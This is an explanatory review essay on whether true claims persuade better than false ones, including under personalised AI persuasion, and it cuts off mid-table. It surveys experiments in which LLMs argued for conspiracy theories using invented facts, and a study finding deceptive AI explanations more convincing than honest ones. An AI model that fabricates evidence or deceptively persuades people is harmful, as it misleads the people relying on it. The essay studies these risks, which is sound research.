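# Does truth keep its persuasive advantage when arguments are tailored to each individual?

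## What would it mean for truth to have a persuasive advantage?

Truth has a persuasive advantage if arguing for a true claim changes minds more effectively than arguing for a false one, other things equal. The size of that difference is the truth advantage. Interest in measuring it has grown since large language models (LLMs), AI systems trained on text to write and converse, became able to argue either side of almost any question with anyone. An LLM can also tailor its argument to each person at very little cost. Tailoring might weaken the advantage if truth does well because everyone hears the same public case and can find its flaws together, but it might strengthen the advantage if truth does well because people get answers to their own doubts.

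The belief that truth has such an advantage is old. In *Areopagitica*, his 1644 attack on the licensing of books, the poet John Milton asked, "who ever knew Truth put to the worse, in a free and open encounter?" Two centuries later, John Stuart Mill put it more cautiously in *On Liberty*: "Wrong opinions and practices gradually yield to fact and argument." Mill thought ninety-nine people in a hundred were incapable of judging any matter that is not self-evident, but he trusted people to correct their errors over time if they kept listening to objections.

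*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes that people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves by judging debates between two of them. This proposal also depends on truth having a persuasive advantage, specifically on the claim that in such debates "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

### The basic experiment

Most of the evidence comes from variations on one design. Researchers ask people how strongly they believe a claim, randomly assign them an argument for the true side or the false side, and then ask again. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average at the start, so a difference in how far their beliefs move should come from the arguments.

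Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and to rate their belief in it from 0 to 100. An LLM then argued either for or against the theory, and the participants rated their belief again. It mattered that the participants were unsure, because an experiment that tried to talk believers out of their theories and sceptics into them would have compared two kinds of people as well as two kinds of argument.

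In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) used a quiz instead. Participants answered ten two-choice questions and earned money for correct answers. For each question, the persuader, either a person or an LLM, was randomly assigned to push the right answer or the wrong one. Another group took the quiz with no persuader, as a baseline. Costello and colleagues left out such a group because earlier experiments had found almost no change among people who chatted with the AI about something unrelated.

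The argument can also be a static message, which cannot respond to its reader. *A Hybrid Theory and Data-driven Approach to Persuasion Detection* (2025) describes a set of such messages collected by Fay and colleagues. They told some writers to use true information, some false information, and some any mix of the two. Ten readers then rated each message on several measures, including how much it had changed their belief.

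Fay and colleagues varied whether the information in the message was true, whereas Costello and colleagues varied whether the conclusion was true. True information can be used to support a false conclusion. For example, someone can argue that the moon landings were staged by accurately pointing out that the flag ripples in the footage and that the photographs show no stars. Costello and colleagues call the truth of each statement "local" and the truth of the overall conclusion "global". The truth advantage concerns global truth. In their experiments, the LLM nearly always argued for the truth when it argued against a theory, since an automated fact-check classed 91% of the participants' theories as false and only 2% as true.

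These experiments test something narrower than what Milton and Mill had in mind. The listener usually hears a persuader once, for a few minutes, and no opponent replies. An experiment of this kind that found no truth advantage would not refute Mill, whose claim was about what happens after years of public argument. It would be a bigger problem for anyone who expects a person to see through a single bad argument unaided.

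The second belief rating is also hard to replace with something easier to collect, such as how much people liked or trusted the persuader. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) summarises experiments that varied an AI agent's emotional language and apparent personality in conversations about giving to charity. Trust and empathy changed, but decisions to donate did not change consistently with them.

### Three ways to score the same result

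Suppose that 80 out of 100 people answer a question with two possible answers correctly unaided. In a similar group of 100 who hear an argument for the true answer, 90 are right. In another 100 who hear an argument for the false answer, 60 are right. Truth has the advantage if one counts the people who end up agreeing with the argument they heard (90 against 40), but not if one counts how far each argument moved the total from the unaided 80 (10 against 20).

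| Measure | Argument for the truth | Argument for the falsehood | Which does better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | 90% | 40% | Truth |
| Shift from baseline | 10 points | 20 points | Falsehood |
| Share moved | 10 of 20 (50%) | 20 of 80 (25%) | Truth |

The agreement rate is the share of people who end up on the persuader's side, regardless of what they would have believed unaided. It is simple but can badly mislead, because truth can start with a large lead. In the example, a persuader who stayed silent would score 80% when assigned the truth and 20% when assigned the falsehood, a lead of 60 points for truth. After persuasion, the lead is 50 points. In general, if a share *b* of people are right unaided, truth's head start is 2*b* − 1. When exactly half are right unaided, the head start is zero and all three measures show the same side ahead.

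The shift from baseline is the change in the share of people giving the right answer, compared with people whom nobody tried to persuade. This measure removes the head start, but a high baseline limits how much arguments for the truth can improve it. In the example, an argument for the truth could add at most 20 points, while an argument for the falsehood could take away as many as 80. In the quiz used by Liu and colleagues, participants who took it alone got 70.2% of answers right. The researchers caution that this left less room for honest persuasion to help than for deceptive persuasion to hurt, and they suggest that future experiments use questions that closer to half of people get right.

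The share moved corrects for the ceiling by dividing the shift by the share of people who could have moved in that direction, which leaves out "preaching to the converted". Economists call it the persuasion rate. DellaVigna and Kaplan introduced it in 2007 to study biased news and voting, and Jun and Lee (2024) define it formally in *Learning the Effect of Persuasion via Difference-In-Differences*. The simple calculation assumes that nobody moves the wrong way, which Jun and Lee call the no-backlash condition. Suppose an argument for the truth raises the number of people who are right from 80 to 90 out of 100, but drives 4 of the 80 who would have been right without it to the wrong answer. It must then have won over 14 of the other 20, so the real share moved is 70% instead of 50%. When there is backlash, the simple calculation gives only a lower limit.

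Even the share of people moved does not isolate the strength of the arguments. Suppose the 80 right answers come from 60 people who know the answer and 20 who guess right, while the other 20 people guess wrong. The argument for the truth persuades 10 of the 20 who guessed wrong. The argument for the falsehood persuades 10 of the 20 who guessed right and 10 of the 60 who knew. These totals are the same as before, but the two arguments did equally well among the guessers. Truth's lead comes entirely from the resistance of people who already knew the answer.

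Researchers can also avoid the problem by making sure that everyone starts out disagreeing with the advisor. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, gave people two-option reasoning questions and then had an advisor discuss five of them. On the last of the five, the advisor always argued against the participant's own answer. The agreement rate is then close to the share of people the advisor moved, but it also includes people who would have changed their answer anyway. The researchers estimated the chance of such an unprompted switch as (1 − *c*)/2, where *c* is the participant's confidence on a scale from 0 to 1, so it ranges from 50% for someone with no confidence to zero for someone who is certain. In their first experiment, which used the questions people were least sure about, this chance averaged 40%, so an agreement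 rate of 45% would have been little evidence of persuasion.

The right measure depends on the question. The agreement rate is best for predicting how often a judge will end up with the correct answer. The shift from baseline is best for estimating how persuasive AI affects the accuracy of people's beliefs. The share moved comes closest to a fair comparison of the arguments, subject to the problem with guessers. Because the same data can support opposite conclusions under different measures, later sections name the measure behind each result.

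### What counts as tailoring

Take a persuader who is arguing, correctly, that nuclear power causes few deaths for the electricity it produces.

- **Profile tailoring** fits the argument to what the persuader knows of a person's demographics, personality, politics or values. Knowing that the listener is a farmer, the persuader compares the risk with that of farm machinery.
- **Belief tailoring** fits the argument to the particular reasons a person gives for what they believe. The listener has written that she distrusts nuclear power because of Chernobyl, so the persuader goes through the design of that reactor and the death toll.
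- **Conversational adaptation** adjusts the argument turn by turn to the person's replies, with or without a stored profile. The listener answers that she worries more about the waste, and the persuader drops Chernobyl and talks about waste.

*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) tested profile tailoring by comparing donation appeals fitted to the recipient, generic appeals, and appeals fitted to somebody else. The mismatched appeals did worse than the generic ones, so tailoring based on a wrong guess about the listener can be less persuasive than not tailoring at all. Costello and colleagues' experiments used belief tailoring, because the LLM argued about a theory that the participant had chosen and described. Every participant got this tailoring, whichever side the LLM took, so the experiments varied truth but not tailoring.

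Conversational adaptation is the hardest of these to switch off, since any live chat includes some of it. When an experiment compares a chatbot that has a profile of the listener with one that doesn't, both still adapt to what the listener types, so the comparison measures only what the profile adds. *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025) summarises work by Argyle and colleagues that did treat targeting by profile and interactive elaboration as separate strategies. To find out whether truth keeps its advantage under tailoring, an experiment needs true and false arguments, each in a tailored and an untailored version, and few experiments include all four.

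### What truth gets confused with

"Other things equal" is the difficult part of the definition because researchers can randomly assign people to see a true or a false claim, but they cannot change whether a claim is true without changing something else about it.

People have often met true claims before, at school or in the news, and they tend to trust what they have heard before. But familiarity can also limit how much an argument persuades, because listeners who know the standard case have already been persuaded as far as it can persuade them. In Costello and colleagues' first experiment, participants rated the LLM that argued for the conspiracy as giving them more new information than the LLM that argued against it (6.15 against 5.14 on a ten-point scale). Some of that information was new because the LLM had made it up. A falsehood might therefore persuade because it is new, and a comparison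 that ignored this would understate how well truth does when both sides' arguments are equally new.

Prior plausibility is separate from novelty, since a claim can be new to someone and still sound right. Milton thought that truth at first sight is often "more unsightly and unplausible than many errors". In a study, whether true answers sound more plausible than false ones depends a lot on which questions the researchers pick. Jones and colleagues wanted questions that people would find hard, and when 90 students tried them, average accuracy was 47%, with individual questions ranging from 19% to 88%. On a set like that, the true answer sounds, if anything, slightly less likely on average than the false one.

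As a partial check, their third experiment gave some participants only a hint that stated an answer without reasons. If true answers won by sounding right, they should have won here too, but among participants who got no feedback and disagreed with the hint, 25% accepted a true one and 32% a false one. In conversation, the figures were 81% and 48%. This suggests that the arguing itself added to truth's advantage. However, an advisor who was right on one of these questions was right on all of them, and participants may have noticed, which weakens the evidence. On the first question, when they could not yet have seen this pattern, the gap in conversation was only 65% to 59%, too small to distinguish from chance.

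The listener's confidence made a larger difference. Jones and colleagues pooled their four experiments, keeping only the questions where participants could not infer the answer from the advisor's past record. When participants were 50% confident in their own answer, the agreement rate was about 1 percentage point higher for LLMs arguing for the truth than for LLMs arguing against it. At 90% confidence, the gap was about 17 points. Nearly all of the change came from people who were right to begin with. As confidence rose from 50% to 90%, the LLM's predicted success in talking people out of right answers fell from 82% to 60%, while its success in talking them out of wrong answers fell only from 83% to 77%. This would be expected if confidence is based on knowledge more often when the answer is right than when it is wrong.

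It is debatable whether this is a confound or simply how truth gains its advantage. Either way, the choice of participants partly determines the result. To make their comparison fair, Costello and colleagues recruited people who were unsure, but this excluded the people among whom Jones and colleagues found the advantage. The pattern also means that truth has the least advantage on questions people know little about, where they are most likely to ask for advice.

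A truth advantage could also come from what the persuader believes. LLMs mostly give true answers to questions like these when nobody tells them what to argue, so an LLM that argues for the truth is usually also arguing for its own default answer. Jones and colleagues say that the two are "entirely confounded" in their LLM conversations. This may matter because *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) found that models persuaded better when they defended positions in line with their prior beliefs, although their arguments *against* those beliefs were rated higher for quality in side-by-side comparison. An LLM may also try less hard when it argues for a falsehood. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, the LLM abandoned its assigned side in 8% of the conversations where that side was false, and in one of the 1,467 where it was true. When such conversations were left out of the pooled data,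 the LLMs' overall truth advantage fell slightly below statistical significance, but the effect of confidence remained.

Because people are often wrong, experiments with human persuaders can separate the effect of truth from the effect of belief. In Jones and colleagues' fourth experiment, persuaders answered each question themselves before learning which side they had to argue. On the final question, they did about equally well arguing for their original answer (50%) and against it (48%), so sincerity alone cannot explain the truth advantage. When they argued against their original answer, they succeeded 74% of the time if the assigned answer was true and 26% if it was false. When they argued for their original answer, the gap was much smaller, at 56% to 43%. These percentages come from only 123 conversations, but they suggest that part of truth's advantage among people may come from the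 difficulty of arguing for something they know is false. An LLM need not share that difficulty. An equivalent test would use questions the model gets wrong and compare how well it argues for the right answer and for its own.

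## Why might truth win an argument?

True claims often have more evidence behind them and better answers to objections than false ones do. This helps a persuader only if listeners can recognise good evidence and good answers, or if someone else points out the bad ones. Theories of truth's advantage differ mainly in how they explain the way listeners come to tell good evidence and answers from bad ones.

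### Milton and Mill

Milton expected truth to win in open contest. He imagined a man who has worked hard for his findings, put his reasons in order, answered every objection and then "calls out his adversary into the plain". He thought public refutation was the surest way to suppress a falsehood. His argument depends on both sides appearing before the same audience. He made an exception for opponents who would shut down the contest, and refused to tolerate Catholicism partly because he believed it would stamp out every other religion.

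Mill was less confident that truth would win. In *On Liberty* he called the idea that truth always triumphs over persecution one of those "pleasant falsehoods" that people repeat until they become commonplaces. By his count, the Reformation broke out at least twenty times before Luther, and the authorities put it down each time. He saw no sign that people are keener on truth than on error. The one real advantage he granted to truth was that even if persecutors wipe out a true opinion several times, somebody will usually rediscover it over the centuries, until it reappears at a time when it can survive. This can work even if true arguments are no more convincing than false ones, as long as people who investigate a question separately arrive at the truth more often than at any particular error.

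Mill also thought that free discussion often makes committed partisans worse, because they reject a truth more violently when an opponent states it. The discussion benefits the "calmer and more disinterested bystander" instead. But he believed that very few people can judge well between two sides when only one has an advocate present, which is the situation of someone chatting alone with a persuasive LLM.

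In *Competition and Truth in the Market for News*, the economists Gentzkow and Shapiro (2008) put Milton's claim in statistical terms: a rational listener who receives many pieces of evidence will come to believe the true statement if the pieces are informative and statistically independent. The second condition is easy to violate. Ten newspapers that reprint the same wire story supply one piece of evidence, and so do ten arguments that an LLM builds on the same flawed source. Gentzkow and Shapiro also cite legal scholars who doubt that the public can tell accurate reporting from inaccurate reporting. One of them wrote in 1978 that scholars "almost universally" rejected the assumptions behind the classic marketplace of ideas.

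### What an ideal listener would do

A more precise result holds even for a single message. Suppose a listener is Bayesian, meaning she updates her beliefs exactly as the rules of probability require, and she knows how likely the persuader is to send each possible message if the claim is true and if it is false. Then, when the claim is true, her belief in it will on average rise or stay the same. Francetich and Kreps (2014) prove this in *Bayesian Inference Does Not Lead You Astray... On Average* and trace it to the statistician I. J. Good, who credited Alan Turing.

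The proof is short. Call her initial belief in the claim, the prior, *π*. For each message *m*, let *r*(*m*) be the probability of receiving it if the claim is true, and *q*(*m*) the probability of receiving it overall. By Bayes' rule, her belief after the message, the posterior, is

*p*(*m*) = *π* *r*(*m*) / *q*(*m*), which rearranges to *r*(*m*) = *p*(*m*) *q*(*m*) / *π*.

To find her average posterior when the claim is true, weight each posterior by the chance of getting that message when the claim is true:

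E[*p* | true] = Σ *r*(*m*) *p*(*m*) = Σ *q*(*m*) *p*(*m*)² / *π* = E[*p*²] / *π*.

Before a listener hears an argument, the average of the posteriors *p* she might end up with must equal her prior *π*, since otherwise she would already have a reason to change her mind. The average of a square is never smaller than the square of the average, so E[*p*²] is at least *π*². Dividing E[*p*²] by *π* gives her average posterior when the claim is true, so that average is at least *π*. It equals *π* only if no message would change her belief.

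Suppose her prior is 0.5 and the persuader's message will move her belief to 0.8 or 0.2, with equal probability. Then E[*p*²] is (0.64 + 0.04) / 2 = 0.34, and dividing by the prior of 0.5 gives 0.68. So if the claim is true, her belief in it rises on average from 50% to 68%. If the claim is false, it falls on average to 32%, because the two averages must themselves average to her prior of 50%. The truth advantage with this listener is 36 percentage points.

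This is only true on average, and an individual message can still mislead. Francetich and Kreps give the example of Alice, who thinks there is a 10% chance that a die is loaded to show a five on 20% of throws instead of one in six. If it is loaded, a single throw still has an 80% chance of showing another number, which would lower her belief that it is loaded to 9.64%. A five would raise her belief to 11.8%, so her average belief after one throw would be 10.06%, slightly higher than before. Even a perfect reasoner can therefore sometimes be more likely to move slightly away from a truth than towards it.

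The proof holds for any strategy the persuader uses, including lying and tailoring, because it assumes that the listener knows the strategy and can discount for it. Real listeners rarely know it. Suppose that a study favours a claim 80% of the time if the claim is true and 20% of the time if it is false. The persuader cites a favourable study, and the listener, assuming it is the only study, raises her belief in the claim from 50% to 80%. But the persuader had looked through ten independent studies and would have cited an unfavourable one only if all ten were unfavourable. If the claim is false, the chance that at least one of the ten is favourable is 89%. The listener's average belief is therefore 74% for a false claim and 80% for a true one, a gap of 6 points, compared with 36 if the persuader had run one study and reported the result either way. Had she known about the search, a favourable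 study would have raised her belief only from 50% to 53%.

If the persuader makes up evidence, the advantage can reverse. A liar can cite a favourable study every time, which brings this trusting listener's confidence in a false claim to 80%. An honest persuader who reports the one real study brings her confidence in a true claim to only 68% on average. This is a realistic worry, since Costello and colleagues' LLM invented some of the information it used to promote conspiracy theories.

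### Opponents with checkable facts

A rival may protect listeners who cannot work out a persuader's strategy. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, asked when competition between self-interested parties reveals all the relevant information. In their model, the listener can verify what the parties say, so they can withhold facts but not make them up.

If the listener is shrewd enough, truth may win even without competition between speakers. Suppose a used car has an inspection score from 1 to 5, which the seller can show or hide. A seller with a 5 will show it. A buyer who sees no score can therefore rule out a 5, which gives a seller with a 4 a reason to show that, and so on down, until the buyer can treat a hidden score as a 1. But this reasoning works only for a buyer who knows that the score exists and what the seller wants.

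Milgrom and Roberts found that competition does not generally protect a listener who lacks this knowledge or sophistication. It can if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, because each then has a reason to reveal what the other has left out. In the example of the ten studies, an opponent could bring up the unfavourable ones. In Gentzkow and Shapiro's restatement of this condition, the listener always learns the truth if they hear from every party and, whatever the truth is, at least one party wants them to have accurate beliefs.

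That last requirement matters a great deal. During the Crédit Mobilier affair, a nineteenth-century American scandal over bribes paid mainly to Republican congressmen, competition between newspapers helped only the people who heard both sides. Gentzkow and Shapiro describe how Democratic and independent papers gave the scandal more space and reported more of the key facts, while Republican papers called the story a slander. Someone who read papers from both camps could work out what had happened, and many people in large cities read more than one paper. Someone who read only a Republican paper was much less likely to learn the important facts in the early weeks.

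The other weak assumption is that nobody can fake a fact. In newer models, where a party can misreport but faces a penalty for it, a listener may learn only part of the truth even from two directly opposed parties. A listener in an online chat is often worse off, because an LLM faces no penalty for inventing a statistic and many people will not look it up. An opponent can say that the statistic is false, but the listener still has to decide whom to believe.

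### People as judges of arguments

The psychological case for truth is that people are better at judging arguments than they seem. In *Why do humans reason*, Mercier and Sperber proposed that the function of human reasoning is to produce arguments that persuade others and to evaluate the arguments others make. People depend heavily on what they learn from one another, which exposes them to mistakes and deception, so they need ways to filter what they hear. Psychologists call this filtering epistemic vigilance. Judging an argument on its merits is one such filter, and it lets people accept a good point even from somebody they have no reason to trust.

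In an interview published by ProSocial World (2018), Mercier and Sperber described people as "biased and lazy" when they produce reasons but "much more objective and demanding" when they evaluate other people's. If this part of their theory is right, a bad argument will often satisfy the person making it but fail to persuade the person hearing it, which would favour truth.

The best evidence comes from puzzles. In one, a bat and a ball together cost $1.10, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Asked what the ball costs, many people say 10 cents, but the right answer is 5. Trouche, Sander and Mercier, in *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups*, gave 42 students in Paris three puzzles of this type. After answering each puzzle, the students read a short argument for either the right or the wrong answer, taken from an earlier participant's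 explanation. The researchers matched the arguments for length and removed any sign of the writer's confidence. Students who had the wrong answer and read an argument for the right one switched to it 45% of the time. None of the students who had the right answer and read an argument for the wrong one switched. Because both figures count only students who disagreed with the argument they read, the number who started with the right answer cannot explain the difference.

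Group discussion has a similar effect. In the Wason selection task, people see four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, and must decide which to turn over to test a rule such as "if there is a vowel on one side, there is an even number on the other". If the cards show E, K, 4 and 7, the answer is E and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule. Trouche and colleagues report that 10% to 20% of people solve this task alone, while 70% to 80% solved it in an experiment where they discussed it in small groups. Usually, if one member understands the problem, the group adopts that member's answer, a pattern psychologists call "truth wins".

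Two findings suggest that the arguments themselves persuade people. *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs*, by Claidière, Trouche and Mercier, found that a counterintuitive right answer spread through large groups when members could discuss it, but little or not at all when they could only show each other their answers. Trouche and colleagues also ran group discussions with adults and with ten-year-olds. Afterward, many participants could solve new problems of the same kind alone, which they could hardly have done by merely deferring to someone.

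Other researchers have found that people can follow a confident partner who is wrong. In one experiment that Trouche and colleagues review, pairs of people worked on easy mathematical problems. All 24 pairs adopted the more confident partner's answer when it was right, but 7 of 12 pairs also did so when it was wrong. Trouche and colleagues respond that someone who guessed the right answer cannot explain it, so they chose problems where nearly everyone with the right answer understood why it was right. In their own groups, the person with the right answer nearly always prevailed, even when someone else was more confident. But they describe these problems as a limiting case, where arguments are most likely to matter, so the result shows that people can judge arguments well but not how often they do.

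The arguments for wrong answers in these experiments were also weak. The one for 10 cents did little more than repeat the mistake, which gave a student who had already recognized it no reason to change back. Someone trying to deceive the student could have made a more persuasive argument. The LLMs in Jones and colleagues' experiments talked many people out of right answers to reasoning questions.

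Outside puzzles, listeners may not have an argument they can check by thinking. In *Why Don't People Lie More* (Gneezy and Serra-Garcia, 2025), 100 students each recorded two 30-second videos, one about a real news story and one about a story they had made up. The students earned money if a viewer believed them. The 193 viewers knew about this payment, knew that half the videos were false, and earned money for guessing correctly. They believed 56% of the true videos and 52% of the false ones, an advantage of 4 percentage points for truth. The students had expected 67% and 51%, an advantage of 16 points.

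People seem to make the opposite mistake about puzzles. In the six studies in *Experts and laymen grossly underestimate the benefits of argumentation for reasoning*, Mercier, Trouche and colleagues found that most people, including specialists, underestimated how much discussion helps with the Wason task. Intuition may therefore be a poor guide to how persuasive the truth will be in either setting.

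Researchers also disagree about whether arguing to win helps. In a review of the argumentative theory, Mercier holds that more conflict between opinions leads to better outcomes, because people then spend more of their effort evaluating arguments than producing them. *Arrogance, Polarisation and Arguing to Win* counters that competitive and defensive motives make people overconfident and less responsive to counter-evidence. The disagreement is partly about which groups are meant. Mercier (2025), in *Reasoning and Argumentation*, concludes that discussion helps when the members disagree but have common incentives, as when everyone wants to solve the puzzle. A persuader assigned to defend a falsehood does not share the listener's interest in getting the answer right.

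### Where truth should do best

On all of these accounts, truth should have its largest advantage where listeners can check what they hear. Checking the answer to the bat-and-ball problem takes a few seconds of arithmetic, but checking a claim about vaccine trials or a political assassination requires a search. Someone who does not search may find invented evidence as convincing as real evidence. The advantage should therefore grow when people have the time, the means and a reason to look things up.

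Truth's advantage should also be larger among people who already know something about the subject, as Jones and colleagues' results on confidence suggest. But Mill warned that people who hold a true opinion without knowing the grounds for it tend to give way "before the slightest semblance of an argument". For example, nearly everyone believes that the moon landings happened, but far fewer people could explain why the flag appears to ripple. If Mill is right, knowing the reasons protects people better than being sure of the answer, and confidence ratings don't measure whether people know the reasons.

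An opponent should help most when the listener would not have noticed what the first persuader left out. The benefit should be smaller when both sides can make up facts that the listener cannot check.

Tailoring could strengthen or weaken truth's advantage. In a conversation, listeners can raise their own doubts, and the side with the truth should usually have better answers to them. This already happens in the group discussions where truth wins. But tailoring also makes a persuader's strategy harder to work out, because people who see only the arguments chosen for them cannot tell what others heard. An opponent also cannot answer a message sent in private.

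## Do true messages persuade better when everyone receives the same text?

Experiments with static messages test whether truth has a persuasive advantage without tailoring. Some varied whether the material in a message was true, and others varied whether its conclusion was true. The results are mixed, partly because the experiments measured persuasion differently.

### Messages written to be true or false

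Fay, Ransom and colleagues (2025), in *Truth over falsehood*, ran four experiments with 4,607 people in all. In the first two, the "persuasion game", writers had to produce a short message to convince others of a claim. In the other two, the "attention game", the message had to attract as much attention as possible. People wrote the messages in the first and third experiments, and GPT-3.5, an early LLM from OpenAI, wrote them in the second and fourth. Some writers had to use information they believed to be true, some had to use information they believed to be false, and some could use anything. Other people then rated the messages.

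In all four experiments, readers found messages written to be true more persuasive than those written to be false, and were more willing to share them. The true messages also shifted readers' beliefs more in the direction of the claim. Setionago (2026) reports in *New research suggests truth has a natural competitive edge over misinformation* that the false messages often left readers believing the claim less. GPT-3.5's messages scored higher than people's for persuasion and sharing, particularly when it was instructed to be truthful. Fay and colleagues titled an earlier version of the paper *Truth Wins*. In the published version they claim a "competitive edge" for truth, which is closer to what they tested, because they never showed the same reader a true message in competition with a false one.

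How true a message seemed was the main influence on how much it persuaded, but this finding is less secure than the rest. The same readers rated both truth and persuasiveness, so someone persuaded for another reason, such as good writing, may then have rated the message as more truthful. The quality of the writing may well have differed between true and false messages, since Jones and colleagues' results suggest that people argue badly for things they know to be false. A reader could notice the awkward writing without noticing the falsehood.

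Sharing instead depended mostly on whether a message aroused positive emotions and gave people a way to engage with others. This is one reason why data on the spread of false news do not measure persuasion. A widely reported 2018 study of Twitter found that false stories spread faster and further than true ones. But Grabmeier (2023), in *True stories can win out on social media, study finds*, reports that Reddit posts linking to articles that fact-checkers had rated true got nearly twice as many upvotes as posts linking to false ones. Neither finding shows what anyone believed before or after reading. People pass on stories they find funny or shocking without necessarily believing them, and algorithms and bots affect which stories others see. A few heavy users can also make a falsehood look popular. Fay and colleagues cite evidence that a small group of "supersharers" spreads most online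 misinformation.

### Would a capable liar do better?

The false messages in these experiments were probably weaker than the lies people encounter in everyday life. Someone who wants to deceive can surround one lie with true statements and throw away a draft that makes the lie sound less likely. Writers told to use false information had less freedom to do either.

The writers who could use anything were closer to real persuaders, and they mostly told the truth. In the persuasion game, readers rated their messages nearly as truthful as those of writers told to be truthful. In the attention game they were slightly less truthful, but this gained them no extra engagement or sharing.

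They were free to lie and wanted to persuade, but their choice may show only that they expected truth to work better, and people tend to overestimate how much more believable it is. Gneezy and Serra-Garcia described three everyday scenes to 1,011 Americans and asked whether the listener would believe the speaker. In one, a car's owner tells a buyer that the family dog never rode in it. If this was true, 46% of participants expected the buyer to believe it, compared with 27% if it was a lie. The figures were 98% and 71% for a guest who praises a friend's cooking, and 87% and 68% for someone who praises a friend's essay. The speaker used the same words in both versions, so participants must have thought that listeners could somehow tell whether the speaker was being honest.

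In the same researchers' video experiment, the students who recorded the videos had some sense of which of their true videos would be believable, but their predictions about their false videos were unrelated to how believable those videos turned out to be. People who can't predict which of their lies will be believed have an extra reason to tell the truth.

These expectations seem to affect whether people lie. Gneezy and Serra-Garcia had 276 other students choose between describing a real news story on video and making one up. When students earned $10 if a viewer believed their video, whether it was true or false, 94% chose the truth. When a lie earned $20 if believed, 67% chose the truth. But when students earned $20 for lying or $10 for telling the truth, whether or not anyone believed them, only 18% chose the truth.

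Many people probably tell the truth partly because they think it persuades, as Gneezy and Serra-Garcia conclude, but the comparison exaggerates how much this matters. When payment is guaranteed, lying brings a certain extra $10. When payment depends on the viewer, a student who expects to be believed 60% of the time either way gains only $6 on average by lying, so lying is less tempting even for someone who sees no advantage in truth. Beliefs about persuasion alone also cannot explain the 67%. Given what students in the video experiment expected, a lie would earn $10.20 on average and the truth $6.70, so some of those who chose the truth must have disliked lying or disliked the risk. Gneezy and Serra-Garcia's own calculations allow for both.

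A capable deceiver may be able to persuade people without lying. Allen, Tohidi and colleagues (2025), in *Falsehoods Offer No Persuasive Advantage over Selective Facts*, used LLMs to write news articles with a positive or negative slant. Some articles contained only selected facts from mainstream media, while others contained exaggerations or fabrications. The fabrications had a large effect on readers' feelings and opinions, but no larger than that of the selected facts.

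This limits what Fay and colleagues' result shows, because people arguing for false conclusions can also use true material. An experiment has to vary the conclusion to test whether true *conclusions* have an advantage.

### When an AI explains its verdict

In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) did vary the conclusion, and found that false messages had the advantage. In their preregistered experiment, 589 people rated news headlines and about 600 others rated trivia statements on a scale from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating, an AI system called the statement true or false, and participants could revise their answer. Some saw only this verdict, while others also saw an explanation written by GPT-3. About half the verdicts were wrong, but participants learned of the deception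 only at the end.

On the headlines, deceptive explanations changed people's ratings by 0.40 points more than honest ones when the headline was true, and by 0.29 points more when it was false. The researchers had not preregistered this comparison. Like the shift from baseline, this measure also makes deception look more persuasive when people start out closer to the right answer, because honest explanations then have less room to move them.

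Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, combined the results of 67 articles with 194,438 participants and found that people rated true news as more accurate than false news by 1.12 standard deviations, a large difference. An honest AI system will therefore often tell readers what they already think. So Danry and colleagues' result is good evidence that deceptive explanations can change beliefs more than honest ones, but much weaker evidence that deceptive explanations are better arguments.

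Much of the persuasive effect also came from the verdict itself. Without any explanation, a wrong verdict raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. A deceptive explanation added 0.32 and 0.72 points to these effects, so the verdict alone accounted for about 70% of each total. Participants seem to have deferred to what looked like an automated fact-checker, much as some of Jones and colleagues' participants accepted hints without reasons. An ideal listener who knew that the verdicts were wrong half the time would have ignored them.

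Even so, the explanations had an effect of their own, and one of the researchers' examples suggests why. A false headline reported that Planned Parenthood, an American provider of reproductive health care, had announced an "Abort-a-Palooza". The honest explanation was only that the organisation had said nothing about such an event. The deceptive one described a national bus tour, with a named campaign and a stop in Raleigh. The researchers found no significant difference between the two kinds of explanation in length, reading level or tone, but that did not make them equally informative. People who invent an event can add as much detail as they like, but there is often little to report about why something never happened.

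Deceptive explanations were 0.35 points less effective at making people believe false headlines when they would not have supported the verdict even if true. For true headlines, the researchers found no clear difference. This fits the idea that people can detect a flaw they can find by thinking, but not an invented fact. Doing well on puzzles like the bat-and-ball problem did not significantly protect participants against the deceptive explanations. Participants who said they knew more about a headline's topic were slightly more likely to believe a false headline after reading a deceptive explanation, so thinking that one knows a subject may offer little protection, much as Mill feared.

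The trivia half of the experiment deserves less weight. In the paper's example, the "honest" explanation is that an aircraft's black box is black, and the "deceptive" one is that it is bright orange, which is correct. GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 are also far behind current LLMs, which could write both better lies and better honest explanations.

### Do rhetorical tricks help falsehood?

A persuader can also change the rhetoric around a claim without changing the claim itself. *Understanding the impact of persuasion techniques in climate change mis- and disinformation* (Bruns, Gaudeul and Nohlen, 2026) tested seven common techniques on 5,121 people in Germany, France, Ireland, Italy and Poland. Each person read eight short statements about climate change, four true and four false. Five contained a persuasion technique, and the other three were neutral. After each statement, participants rated their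 agreement with its main claim on a six-point scale.

Participants agreed more with the true claims (4.5 on average) than with the false ones (3.31). Part of this gap reflects what they already believed, since most people in these countries accept that climate change is real and that humans cause it. Participants rated each claim only once, after reading about it, so the gap doesn't measure how much more persuasive the true messages were. But the researchers assigned the techniques at random, so the experiment does show how much each technique added to agreement.

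| Technique | Example | Change in agreement with true claims | Change in agreement with false claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appeal to authority | Renowned climate scientists are confident of this | −0.07 | +0.17 |
| Black-and-white fallacy | There are two options and no middle ground | −0.11 | +0.09 |
| Casting doubt | People who disagree lack basic knowledge | −0.11 | −0.05 |
| Name-calling | The other side are paid lobbyists | −0.35 | −0.17 |
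| Thought-terminating cliché | It's that simple | −0.25 | −0.19 |
| Bandwagon | Nearly everyone already knows this | −0.07 | +0.01 |
| Loaded language | It is foolish to think otherwise | −0.11 | −0.11 |

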